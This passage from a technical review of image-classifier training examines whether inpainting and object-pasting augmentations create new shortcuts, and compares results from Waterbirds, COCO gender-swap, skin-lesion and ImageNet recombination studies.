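Poor inpainting probably did affect Shetty and colleagues' segmentation training. Removing objects at random lowered the average overlap between predicted and correct regions from 0.377 to 0.320, which they attribute to large objects such as beds and sofas that are hard to inpaint. When they favoured small objects for removal, the score was 0.379. It was 0.385 when they favoured classes that were already easy for the model and penalised predictions of the removed class at the edited pixels. This penalty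 is a local version of the "not y" loss. The resulting model also did better on real streets without cars, where its overlap for sidewalks was 0.46, compared with 0.40 without augmentation.

### Using edited images indirectly

Some later methods don't train the classifier directly on edited images with a "not y" label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reuses Chang's five fills, rectangles and loss, but applies them to a small separate set of images. For Waterbirds, the method starts with ten images from each combination of bird and background.

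The method trains a small helper network on the edited images. For each ordinary training image, the helper adjusts the classifier's logits, the raw scores that are converted into probabilities. The method then uses the adjusted logits to train the classifier on those ordinary images. Editing traces can affect the classifier only through the helper, which should make it much harder for the classifier to learn to exploit them.

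On Waterbirds, training with edited images gave 91.8% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, compared with 90.1% for the same method without them. The edited images included copies with changed backgrounds as well as copies without birds, so we can't tell how much removing the birds contributed. Most of the benefit seems to come from the balanced set of examples, which the 90.1% version also had.

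Zhou and colleagues compared fills on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. The error rate was 21.9% without edited images and between 19.1% and 19.7% with images whose objects were replaced by grey, shuffled, tiled or GAN-inpainted fills. The choice of fill mattered far less than in Chang's Waterbirds experiment. This would be expected if the classifier had little chance to learn the fills, but the test was mainly about rare classes and used tiny images.

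Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, do show edited images to the classifier, but without a class label. They fine-tune CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. They cover the patches that contribute most to the label, usually the main object, and refill them with patches from other photographs. The loss is

L = CE(x, y) + β‖f₀(x′) − f(x′)‖²,

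where CE is the ordinary classification loss on the unedited photograph, f₀ gives the features of the original CLIP model, f gives those of the model in training, and β sets the weight of the second term. The second term keeps the model's response to the edited image close to what it was before fine-tuning.

A model can't minimize this loss by giving the same output for every edited image, because the target differs from image to image. The researchers tested the models on five sets of unedited images that differ from ordinary ImageNet photographs, including sketches and objects on unusual backgrounds. Covering the object generally worked better than covering its surroundings. The method depends on the original CLIP model, because any shortcut that model uses on the edited images becomes part of the target.

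## Has a model been shown to rely on the traces of inpainting?

At least one experiment has shown a model relying on the traces of inpainting, though the inpainter replaced people with other people instead of removing them. Most studies of object removal measure accuracy on test images, which can't show directly whether a classifier has learned to recognise the fill. A control edit, which is the same kind of edit made where it shouldn't change the label, can. If the classifier's predictions still shift, and shift much more than those of a classifier never trained on edited images, it has probably learned something from the edits themselves.

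Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, ran this test. A generated person can have a blurred face or odd clothing, so the traces of inpainting are probably easier to detect there than in generated grass.

### Swapping the people in photographs

To break the link between gender and objects in COCO, researchers can resample the photographs so that each labelled object appears equally often with both genders. This doesn't balance combinations of objects, or unlabelled properties such as colour. Hirota and colleagues therefore kept each scene and changed the person in it.

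The researchers started with 28,487 training photographs whose captions contained a word such as "woman" or "man", and masked the largest person in each. A diffusion inpainter then filled the masked area using the caption as a prompt, with the gender word either kept or swapped. For each gender, they generated 30 versions and kept the one that best matched the caption and the objects and colours of the original photograph.

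They built two training sets from these images. The all-inpainted set leaves out the original photographs and contains two copies of each, one with an inpainted woman and one with an inpainted man. The mixed set keeps every original and adds one inpainted copy showing the other gender. In both sets, each scene appears equally often with a woman and with a man, so the scene no longer predicts gender.

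In the mixed set, however, inpainting predicts gender. The test photographs show 2.3 men for every woman. If the training photographs have the same ratio, about 70% of the originals show a man and about 70% of the inpainted copies show a woman. A network that recognises inpainting can then get the gender right about 70% of the time from that alone. In the all-inpainted set, every image has the trace, so it doesn't help predict gender.

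### Inpainting a hand or a head

For the control edit, Hirota and colleagues picked a random body part in each test photograph, such as the left hand or the head, and inpainted it with the original caption as the prompt. This edit should not change the person's gender. They then compared the ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions before and after the edit.

The models tested were two classifiers (ResNet-50 and Swin-T, a small vision transformer) and two captioning models (ClipCap and BLIP-2), which write a sentence about the picture. The table shows the ratio of men to women in each model's output on the original test photographs and on the edited ones. The true ratio is 2.3 in both sets of photographs.

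| Model | Trained on originals | Trained on the mixed set | Trained on the all-inpainted set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 1.5 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Swin-T | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| ClipCap | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 2.3 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

After mixed training, "man" made up about 76% of Swin-T's gender predictions on the original photographs and 38% on the edited ones. For ResNet-50, the share fell from 79% to 60%. When all the training images were inpainted, the share fell by only about one percentage point for each classifier.

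This is strong evidence that the models trained on the mixed set used traces of inpainting, because their predictions shifted towards "woman", the more common label among the inpainted training images. The all-inpainted results also count against the main alternative explanation, that the inpainter made people look more feminine. If that were the cause, the predictions of models trained on the all-inpainted set should have shifted strongly too.

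The edit also affected the classifiers trained only on originals, whose ratio fell by 14% and 16%, compared with 60% and 81% after mixed training. Small edits can change such measures even in models that never trained on edited images. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) reports that masking 10% of objects changed the bias scores of LLaVA-OneVision and CLIP, two models that work with both images and text, by 20.1% and 16.6% on average. A researcher who tested only the classifier trained on the mixed set could therefore mistake part of the drop in the ratio for a learned shortcut.

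The test has some weaknesses. Inpainting a head can remove real evidence of gender, so the edit is less neutral than filling a patch of empty sky. The ratios are totals, so they don't show how many individual predictions changed or became wrong. BLIP-2 shifted much less than the other models, perhaps because Hirota and colleagues fine-tuned it in very small steps.

We also can't tell whether the models used the malformed details, the seam, or the autoencoder's mark on the rest of the picture. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* reports that restoring the original background removes the autoencoder's mark, so repeating Hirota's experiment with the background restored would show how much that mark contributed.

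### The effect on ordinary photographs

Mixed training did not bring the predicted ratio of men to women on unedited photographs closer to the true 2.3. The ratio went from 3.5 to 3.7 for the ResNet-50 and from 3.1 to 3.2 for Swin-T. All-inpainted training brought both classifiers closer, to 1.9 and 2.1. But the captioning models, which had matched the true ratio after ordinary training, predicted too few men after all-inpainted training.

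A second test was more favourable to mixed training, which reduced the models' use of the scene, especially on OpenImages. Hirota and colleagues masked the people in the test photographs and counted the gender predictions again, treating a ratio of 1 as unbiased because only the scene remained. The ResNet-50's ratio was 6.3 after training on originals, 4.6 after mixed training and 1.1 after all-inpainted training. On OpenImages, the ratios were 5.2, 1.9 and 1.1.

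The inpainting trace may explain part of the remaining bias. In the mixed set, only the originals lack the trace, and about 70% of them show men. A network could therefore treat the absence of the trace as a sign of "man". This would affect its predictions on every ordinary photograph, because none of them contains an inpainted region.

### Why added images can't balance a biased dataset

Adding equal numbers of inpainted women and men would fix the most obvious fault in the mixed set, because the trace by itself would then not predict gender. But Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no choice of added images removes the problem completely. They generate whole images from text instead of inpainting photographs, but their proof depends only on the numbers of images, so it applies to inpainted copies too.

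Let Y be the label, B the biased attribute, such as the background, and G whether an image is real or synthetic. Suppose that one class appears mostly with one background and another class mostly with a different one. The theorem states that, whatever synthetic images a researcher adds,

P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y).

In other words, the background and the image's source together always carry some information about the label.

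For example, take 1,000 real waterbirds and 1,000 real landbirds, with 95% of each class on its usual background. The obvious way to balance them is to add 900 synthetic waterbirds on land and 900 synthetic landbirds on water:

| | Real, on water | Synthetic, on water | Real, on land | Synthetic, on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 950 | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| Landbirds | 50 | 900 | 950 | 0 |

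Each class now has 950 images on water and 950 on land, and 900 of each class are synthetic. On its own, neither the background nor whether an image is synthetic predicts the label. But 95% of the real birds on water are waterbirds, while none of the synthetic birds on water are. A network that matches the bird to the background in real images and does the opposite in synthetic ones gets 3,700 of the 3,800 images right, or 97%. A network trained on "not y" copies of Waterbirds could use the same rule.

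A different choice of synthetic images wouldn't help. Let W and L be the total numbers of waterbird and landbird images after the additions. If the label were independent of background and source, real images on water would make up the same share of both classes:

950/W = 50/L, so W = 19L.

The same would have to hold for real images on land:

50/W = 950/L, so L = 19W.

They can't both be true. Adding synthetic images changes W and L but not the four counts of real images, which contain the original bias.

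The theorem can hold even when the added images create no new cue. If the researcher instead adds 450 synthetic images of each combination, the background predicts nothing among the synthetic images, and the theorem holds only because the real images keep the old bias. The result also matters only if a network can tell real images from synthetic ones, and it assumes that the real images stay unchanged. Hirota's all-inpainted set avoids the problem because it contains no untouched photographs.

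### Training in two stages

Qraitem and colleagues propose first training a network on a balanced set of synthetic images and then fine-tuning it on the real ones. Because the network never sees both kinds in the same stage, it gains nothing from telling them apart. It can still relearn the original bias in the second stage, so they suggest combining the method with existing ways of reducing that bias.

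They tested this with images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts that named the class and the biased attribute. One of their three datasets was SpuCo Animals, which has two classes of dogs and two of birds, with each class photographed mostly in one kind of place. The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst combination of class and background, averaged over several strengths of bias.

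| Training | Worst-combination accuracy |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6% |
| Real images plus a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% |
| Real images plus synthetic images that even out the groups | 59.5% |
| Real images first, then synthetic | 59.6% |
| Synthetic images first, then real | 72.6% |

Adding synthetic images in a single stage helped a great deal, and the two-stage method helped more. Qraitem and colleagues attribute the difference to networks learning from the mismatch between real and synthetic images. In two-dimensional maps of the networks' features, real and synthetic images formed separate clusters for the networks trained on mixtures of the two, but were closer together for the two-stage network. In a few example images, the regions that influenced the networks trained on mixtures included malformed dog toes.

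These observations are weaker evidence than a control edit would provide. The clusters suggest that the networks distinguish the two sources, but not that the distinction changes their predictions. In the fourth row of the table, training on real images first and synthetic ones second also kept the sources separate, but it did no better than mixing them. Much of the benefit may therefore come from finishing on real images, which resemble the test set. Qraitem and colleagues think that networks trained on synthetic images last overfit those images.

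They also combined the mixtures with existing methods that compensate for imbalances between groups, treating real and synthetic images as separate groups. Averaged over all datasets, this raised the worst-combination accuracy for adding a balanced set from 52.6% to 69.0%, close to the 70.3% for two-stage training alone. This supports their explanation, although the same methods also counter the original bias.

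They also degraded the synthetic face images in the UTKFace dataset with blur, noise and pixelation, which should make them easier to tell from real ones. Accuracy fell by 7.0 and 7.3 points for the two mixtures and by 5.6 points for two-stage training. If the mismatch between real and synthetic images were the main problem, the gap between the mixtures and two-stage training would probably be larger, unless the networks could already tell the two kinds of image apart easily. The results for the mixtures also varied widely.

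A follow-up used synthetic images that look more like the real ones. Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on pictures from each dataset before generating new ones. They then compared three ways of training a ResNet-50:

| Dataset | Real images only | Real and synthetic mixed, groups balanced | Two stages |
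|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 79.1% | 88.1% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 46.7% | 84.1% |
| UTKFace | 74.3% | 70.4% | 76.0% |

In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. Balancing the groups should make gender useless as a sign of hair colour across the mixture of real and synthetic images, yet accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender hardly changed. This would happen if the network distinguished real from synthetic images and kept using gender in the real ones.

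Basu and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the two kinds of image is the cause, but they didn't test a control edit either. Their second stage also retrained only the network's final layer and sampled the classes equally often. This limited how much the biased photographs could change the network's features, so keeping the sources apart may not be the only reason the method did better than mixing them.

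### Coloured patches in pictures of skin

The skin cancer study *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* comes closer to object removal, because its inpainter filled the gaps with background. It used a public collection of skin photographs in which coloured patches appear in about half of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. An ordinary classifier learned to treat a patch as a sign of a benign lesion. When the researchers inserted patches into malignant images, the share it recognised as malignant (its sensitivity) fell from 88.6% to 19.1%.

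They then inpainted the patches in the training images with artificial skin and trained the classifier again. Only benign images had contained patches, so only benign images now contained inpainted skin. This skin was a less obvious sign of "benign" than the patches, but just as reliable. The researchers recognised that the classifier might rely on it and checked whether it did.

The main check was to inpaint random areas of test images that had no patches. Specificity in the table is the share of benign images that a classifier recognised as benign.

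| Classifier | Sensitivity, before → after inpainting | Specificity, before → after inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on original images | 90.2% → 87.0% | 53.7% → 55.9% |
| Trained on inpainted images | 86.8% → 79.3% | 58.6% → 63.2% |

The researchers found little evidence that the retrained classifier associated inpainting with benign lesions. I think that conclusion is slightly too favourable. Both classifiers shifted towards "benign", but the one trained on inpainted images shifted about twice as much, as one would expect if it had learned a weak shortcut.

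However, the effect is small. The additional loss of sensitivity amounts to about 21 of the 492 malignant images in the test set. Some of the random areas also covered part of the lesion. A classifier that can no longer use patches may depend more on the lesion, and would lose more sensitivity when part of it is covered.

Another check is evidence against the classifier relying strongly on traces of inpainting. Instead of inserting patches into the malignant images, the researchers inpainted the same places. The large drops in the predicted probability of cancer did not occur. If the classifier had learned to treat inpainting as a strong sign of "benign", the probability should have fallen much more.

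The retrained classifier recognised 99.3% of the benign images whose patches had been inpainted, compared with 78.8% for the original classifier. Relying on inpainted skin could explain the high score, but the retrained classifier also recognised 99.9% of these images when the patches were still there, so they may be easy for some other reason.

Retraining didn't completely solve the original problem. Inserting patches into malignant images still lowered the retrained classifier's sensitivity from 83.9% to 51.2%, although it had never trained on an image with a patch. The researchers suggest that sensitivity fell because the patches were unfamiliar. They also warn that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to use the inpainted areas.

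### Newer inpainters

Researchers still consider this a real problem. For example, *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) warns that augmentation can lead models to learn synthetic artefacts. But no study seems to have repeated Hirota's control edit with a newer inpainter, and some later studies have trained models on inpainted images with good results.

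The best counterexample comes from *Leveraging Text-to-Image Generation for Handling Spurious Correlation*, by Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar (2025). They used Stable Diffusion 2 to replace landbirds with waterbirds and vice versa, keeping the backgrounds. When they added these images to the untouched Waterbirds training set, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.6% to 93.0%.

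This closely resembles Qraitem's bird example. Nearly all the landbirds they edited were on land and nearly all the waterbirds were on water, so the edited images reversed the usual link between bird and background. A network that used the rule from that example would still have scored low on unedited test images. The large improvement shows that this shortcut didn't dominate, even though it was available.

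Several things may have made the model less likely to rely on this shortcut. In Hirota's mixed set, the trace predicted gender by itself, whereas here it was useful mainly together with the background, and that pairing is probably harder to learn. The original Waterbirds images are also composites, so a seam around the bird doesn't distinguish the edited ones. Yazdan Parast and colleagues also chose the weight of the edited images by validation accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, which would have ruled out weights at which the shortcut did much harm.

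They also discarded 924 of the 2,412 edited images as unsuitable, but accuracy was still 91.3% without this step. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) later reported a lower accuracy of 88.4% for the method, still far above its 70.8% for standard training.

Yadav and colleagues' own method keeps the bird and uses a FLUX inpainter to generate four new backgrounds for every training image. Both classes are inpainted in the same way, so the presence of inpainting alone can't reveal the class. The network first learns to produce similar features for the same bird on different backgrounds. It then learns the labels, with extra weight on whichever combination of bird class and background has the highest error. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 92.5%, or 89.6% without the first step. But they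 list 91.6% for the same kind of weighting without any generated images, so inpainting may have contributed little on this dataset.

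## Does pasting objects onto inpainted backgrounds avoid the problem?

Recombination cuts the object out of one photograph, inpaints the hole, and pastes an object from another photograph onto the inpainted background. The composite takes the label of the pasted object. Unlike a "not y" copy, every composite contains an object of its labeled class, so a network can't predict the label just by detecting the edit.

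### Why the fill stops predicting the class

Let Y be the class of the pasted object and S the photograph that supplies the background. If the program picks S without regard to Y, then

P(Y | S) = P(Y).

The inpainter makes the emptied scene from S alone, so the same equation holds for everything in that scene: the scenery, the inpainting trace, the shape of the old hole, and any feathers the mask missed. It also holds for combinations of these, such as an inpainted patch on a lake, though in the "not y" scheme such combinations can still reveal the label. None of this depends on the quality of the inpainting. For example, a giraffe-shaped patch of smooth grass is no more likely to appear behind a giraffe than behind a sheep.

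The argument doesn't cover anything that comes with the cut-out object. A loose mask around a duck also includes some of the surrounding water, and the seam may look different around fur than around a car door.

This method also assumes that the background is chosen at random. If the program pastes ducks only onto scenes that used to contain ducks, then the lake, the duck-shaped inpainted area and any leftover wing all predict the correct label. If backgrounds are random, a leftover duck wing in a picture labelled "sparrow" is a labelling error rather than a cue to the label.

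Finally, many researchers mix the composites with the original photographs, which are still biased. The theorem of Qraitem and colleagues then applies again, because a network that can distinguish composites from photographs can keep using the background in the photographs.

Dundar and Garcia-Dorado (2017) ran an early experiment in *Context Augmentation for Convolutional Neural Networks*. They outlined the objects in 500 small photographs by hand, 50 from each of ten classes, and filled the holes with matching patches from the rest of the picture. A small network trained on the original photographs scored 47.4% on ordinary test photographs. Training on objects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class, which deliberately kept the link between object and background, raised this to 54.4%. Using backgrounds from all classes gave only 48.5%.

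The own-class composites had an advantage in this test, because the backgrounds in ordinary test photographs help predict the object's class. A network trained only on the emptied backgrounds reached 31.3% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The experiment didn't test unusual backgrounds, so it doesn't show which network would do better on, for example, a ship in a car park.

### Training without a single exception

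Roder and Schweighofer's AutoBackSwap follows the random scheme closely and trains the classifier only on composites. Its detector divides a picture into a 16-by-16 grid and estimates whether each patch belongs to the object. One person labelled the 287 Waterbirds pictures for the detector in a little over four hours.

The method makes two masks from the detector's output. A tight mask cuts out the bird with as little scenery as possible, and a larger one removes the whole bird from the background so that the inpainter has no leftover parts to extend. The program then rotates, resizes and shifts the bird and pastes it onto an inpainted background from one of the two bird classes, chosen at random.

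Roder and Schweighofer trained ResNet-50s on Waterbirds, once with the full training set and once without the 240 pictures of birds on unusual backgrounds. In the reduced set, the background predicts the bird perfectly. The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

| Training | Full training set | No unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Final layer retrained on balanced groups | 90.7% | 15.1% |
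| Chang's augmentation | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0% | 92.2% |

Methods that give more weight to images with unusual backgrounds have no images to upweight when there are none. AutoBackSwap hardly needs such images because it makes its own. With a vision transformer and no unusual backgrounds, AutoBackSwap scored 89.8% and Chang's augmentation scored 45.5%, a much larger gap, although Roder and Schweighofer didn't retune any method for the new network.

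Comparing AutoBackSwap with Chang's augmentation is informative because both used the same inpainter, AOT-GAN. With Chang's augmentation, a classifier can still use the background differently in edited and unedited images, which AutoBackSwap prevents. This may explain the gap in their results, but the methods also differ in their losses and in how they change the images. Roder and Schweighofer also gave Chang's augmentation exact bird outlines instead of rectangles, which adds mask leakage.

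### How much does the fill matter?

If the fill no longer predicts the label, its quality should matter much less than it did in Chang and colleagues' experiments, where the best and worst fills were 14 points apart on flipped backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer tested this by replacing AOT-GAN with simpler fills. AOT-GAN did best, but by only about 2 points on the worst combination. Scrambled patches, scrambled pixels and the picture's average colour came close, while constant grey and random noise did worst.

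This supports the argument well, but another possible explanation is that the pasted bird covers part of the old hole, which would make a poor fill less noticeable.

How the backgrounds were chosen also made little difference. Without unusual training pictures, drawing water and land equally often gave 92.2%, as did drawing the two bird classes equally often, and drawing from all backgrounds at once gave 91.7%. All three methods choose a background without regard to which bird the program will paste, so the equation above holds for each.

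The choice of mask mattered more. Accuracy fell sharply when the detector was trained on tight masks, which marked only patches entirely inside the bird, but very little with loose masks, which marked every patch touching the bird. Tight masks leave pieces of the old bird in the background and also cut pieces off the new one, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The small drop with loose masks suggests that a rim of old scenery around the bird is a fairly weak cue, at least when the rest of the picture conflicts with it half the time.

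These results don't show how recombination affects a classifier on ordinary photographs, because the benchmarks use composite or generated images. Waterbirds test pictures are composites, so a network trained on pasted birds is also tested on pasted birds. The other two benchmarks in the study consist of images from text-to-image models. On one of them, a set of dog pictures called Spawrious, AutoBackSwap was best or tied for best among the trained methods in nine of twelve comparisons, but in the easiest setting its worst-group accuracy of 88.9% was no better than the 89.1% from standard training.

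### Recombination on ImageNet

Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025), in *ForAug*, applied recombination to all of ImageNet and tested the resulting networks on unedited photographs. They found the objects with Grounded SAM, a segmentation model that takes text prompts. Each prompt named the class and a broader category, for example "a sorrel, a type of horse". They tried up to three levels of category, which could give up to three different masks. They then used LaMa or Attentive Eraser, a diffusion-based object remover, to fill the hole left by each object.

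To choose among the masks, they used six classifiers trained on the original ImageNet:

score = log F + log(1 − B) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|).

F is the average probability of the correct class when the classifiers are given only the cut-out object on grey, B is the same average for the background with the object removed, and s is the object's size relative to the background. A background that still looks like the class raises B, which lowers the score. For example, raising B from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the score by 0.59.

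This filter helps, but it picks the best mask for each photograph and keeps the resulting background even if B is still high. It also can't distinguish a duck's leftover wing from a lake, which is just a place where ducks are often found, so it favours masks that erase some of the lake too.

Removing every object is harder when an image contains several. On ImageNet's validation images, the masks covered 98.2% of the annotated objects in images with one object, but 74.2% in images with three and 66.8% in images with four. Nauen and colleagues argue that the objects left behind are probably inconspicuous. When backgrounds are chosen at random, these leftover objects at least don't favour the correct label.

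The researchers also discarded backgrounds that were at least 80% fill, because these looked synthetic. That removed 10% of backgrounds overall, but 70% of those from the class "odometer". This uneven loss would make odometers keep reappearing on the same few scenes if each object had to go onto a background from its own class, but not if any object can go onto any background.

### What recombination changed

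On ordinary ImageNet photographs, accuracy rose from 79.1% to 81.4% for a small vision transformer and from 77.6% to 81.1% for a medium-sized one, but only from 78.3% to 78.8% for a ResNet-50. The medium transformer also gained 16 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of real photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong. These test photographs contain no pasted objects or inpainted holes, so the gains can't come from recognising the edits.

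Nauen and colleagues built the method up in steps, which shows where the gain for the small transformer came from:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, no pasting | 79.1% |
| Objects pasted onto photographs that still contain their own object | 43.0% |
| The same, with the old object inpainted away | 68.7% |
| The same, with original photographs mixed in | 81.2% |
| The same, with softened edges | 81.3% |
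| The same, without backgrounds that are mostly fill | 81.4% |

Removing the original object from the background made a large difference, because otherwise each picture shows two objects but is labeled for only one. The choice of inpainter mattered little. In tests on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Attentive Eraser beat LaMa by about half a point on average, but LaMa did better with one of the two networks.

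The 68.7% is more worrying, since it is 10 points below the result of training on original photographs. Composites alone worked much less well than original photographs on ImageNet, although they worked better on TinyImageNet for the same kind of network. The final method therefore mixes in original photographs, which bring back the old link between object and background.

Nauen and colleagues increased the share of original photographs as training went on, which seems to help. On TinyImageNet, the small transformer reached 74.9% with a steady increase and 73.2% with a steady decrease. Qraitem and colleagues had also found that finishing on real images worked better than finishing on synthetic ones.

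Random backgrounds also did best here, unlike in the 2017 experiment. The small transformer reached 69.9% on TinyImageNet with each object pasted back onto its own inpainted background, 75.5% with backgrounds from its class, and 77.5% with backgrounds from any class. One likely reason for the difference from 2017 is that Dundar and Garcia-Dorado trained on composites alone, while these networks could still learn the usual scenes from the original photographs.

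### Did the bias go down?

Nauen and colleagues measured reliance on the background as the drop in accuracy when an object moves from a usual background to an unusual one. With recombination, the drop shrank for all their transformers, including when they were tested on CounterAnimal, a set of photographs of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. CounterAnimal doesn't use pasted objects, so this is good evidence that recombination reduced a real bias.

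Their results on the Corner Cases images of Fatima and colleagues are harder to interpret. With a medium-sized object in the centre, the medium transformer's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 47.6% on random backgrounds and from 51.5% to 65.3% on the object's own background. These test images contain pasted objects and LaMa fills, as do many of the training images, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the edits. The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds still narrowed, from 24.2 to 17.7 points, but for a ResNet-50 it narrowed only from 21.4 to 20.0.

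Recombination can also weaken cues unrelated to the background, such as object position. ImageNet objects are usually near the middle of the picture, but Nauen and colleagues pasted theirs at random positions. The relative drop in accuracy for off-centre objects fell from 23.2% to 16.9% for the medium transformer and from 24.0% to 16.4% for the ResNet-50, but rose slightly for one small transformer with a different training recipe.

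### Does the seam need blending?

In classification, a seam around the pasted object appears in composites of every class, so its presence alone can't reveal the label. In object detection, however, the network must find where the objects are, and a seam marks their exact location.

Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) ran into this problem in *Cut, Paste and Learn* when training a detector to find particular grocery products. They pasted cut-out images of the products onto photographs of indoor scenes and tested the detector on real kitchens. The table gives mean average precision, where a detection counts as correct only if its box sufficiently overlaps the true one.

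| How they pasted the products | Score |
|---|---|
| No blending | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which also adjusts the lighting | 58.4 |
| A mixture of all these | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different blending | 73.7 |
| The same, plus other pasted objects to ignore | 76.2 |

Varying the blending worked much better than using any single kind. When only the edges change between copies of a scene and the correct answer stays the same, training discourages the detector from relying on the edges. Pasting in objects other than the target products counters the shortcut more directly, because a seam then no longer guarantees that a target product is present. It also makes the scenes more cluttered, like real kitchens, which may account for part of the gain.

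Three years later, Ghiasi, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Simple Copy-Paste is a Strong Data Augmentation Method for Instance Segmentation*, found that pasting objects without blending worked about as well as blurring their edges. They copied random objects from one COCO photograph into another and trained networks to find and outline every object. Copy-paste improved box detection by an average of 1.3 points across seven networks.

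The two findings are probably compatible. In the synthetic scenes of Dwibedi and colleagues, every product the detector has to find is pasted in, so it can find them all during training by looking for seams. Ghiasi and colleagues paste into photographs that already contain labelled objects without seams, and a network that looked only for seams would miss them. Ghiasi and colleagues list this difference between the studies but don't test whether it explains the results. Their dataset was also far larger.

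Later work is just as divided about blending. *Data Augmentation For Small Object using Fast AutoAugment* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blurring the edges lowered performance and the objects still looked unnatural. *DeePaste* (2021) inpaints a narrow gap around the pasted object and reports that this improves detection. According to *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection* (2026), a very small model for detecting drones overfitted to the artificial edges despite careful pasting. The paper attributes this to the model's low capacity.

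An easy precaution is to change colour and sharpness only after pasting, as *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) does. If the object and background get separate random changes, the mismatch between them reveals the boundary.

Softening the edges improved classification by 0.1 points in the ImageNet experiment, which is consistent with the seam carrying little information about the class. A seam could still become a cue if its appearance varied with the class, for example if the segmentation model cut out cars cleanly but left a halo around dogs. These experiments don't compare seams between classes.

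### Keeping the object and inpainting the rest

The reverse edit keeps the object and generates a new background around it. This needs no pasting, so the object's position and size don't change. But the inpainter has to fill in most of the image using the object as context, and it can add parts of the object to the background, as Agarwal and Nguyen saw with feathers and beaks.

Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, developed a version for medical images. They assume that a hospital has many labelled images from one source and about 100 unlabelled images from the place where it wants to use the classifier. The method has three steps:

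1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion on the labelled images, with the class name in each prompt.
2. Remove the objects from the unlabelled images with LaMa, and teach the diffusion model a new word for the style of what remains.
3. Protect the important region of each labelled image with a mask and inpaint everything else, using a prompt that contains both the class name and the new word.

The classifier then trains on the original and the edited images together.

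In the MaskMedPaint skin cancer experiment, every malignant lesion in the training set had a ruler beside it and no benign lesion did. On test images with this link reversed, standard training scored 14.6% and MaskMedPaint scored 34.4%. Blacking out everything except the lesion scored 38.5%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Guessing would score 50%, because the reversed test set has equal numbers of malignant and benign images. MaskMedPaint weakened the shortcut, but the classifier's predictions still followed the rulers more often than not.

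The edited images help to explain this. According to a separate ruler classifier, the method added rulers to 39.3% of benign images and removed them from 46.9% of malignant ones. Rulers therefore remained in about 53% of the edited malignant images, a higher share than in the benign ones. The prompt is a likely cause, because the diffusion model learned the word "malignant" from pictures that all contained rulers, and the same word then guided the inpainting. Jin and colleagues didn't test prompts without the class name.

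On a version of Waterbirds with no unusual backgrounds in training, the method moved 59.8% of waterbirds onto land and 37.2% of landbirds onto water. Roughly 40% of the edited waterbirds and 37% of the edited landbirds therefore had water backgrounds, which is almost balanced. Accuracy on unusual backgrounds rose from 26.4% to 57.1%. The biased original pictures stayed in the training set, which may be one reason accuracy didn't rise further.

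For chest X-rays from a different hospital system, the method raised AUC from 0.490 to 0.546, which is still close to guessing. Jin and colleagues also warn that the method can't remove a shortcut inside the protected region, such as optic disc size in Sourget and colleagues' glaucoma images. With only 10 to 20 images from the new source, the diffusion model tended to memorise them and produce less varied backgrounds.

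They recommend collecting real images where possible. In their Waterbirds experiment, adding 100 real images with unusual backgrounds from the dataset helped about as much as adding 2,500 generated images, and doubling the generated images to 5,000 improved results only slightly more.

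## Which precautions work, and how can one test for the problem?

The most direct precaution is to choose which images to edit so that the edits don't reveal the label. Plumb and colleagues based their method, SPIRE (Spurious Pattern Identification and REpair), on this idea.

### Balancing rackets, people and grey boxes

Their main example is a classifier that predicts whether a COCO photograph contains a tennis racket. It was right for 86.6% of racket photographs that also showed a person, but only 41.2% of those that didn't. When the researchers covered the people with grey boxes and left the racket visible, the classifier's prediction changed 63% of the time.

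SPIRE sorts the training photographs into four groups: racket and person, racket only, person only, and neither. It then adds edited copies to the groups that are too small. For example, it can make a "racket only" image by covering the person in an image that has both, or by pasting a racket into an image that has neither. The copies should break the link between rackets and people, and they should also satisfy

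P(racket | trace) = 0.5,

so that a grey box or an oddly placed object doesn't settle the answer.

Plumb and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset of 200 images in which 90% of the images with a person also contain the main object. The table compares SPIRE with the random removal used by Shetty and colleagues.

| Group | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
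| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

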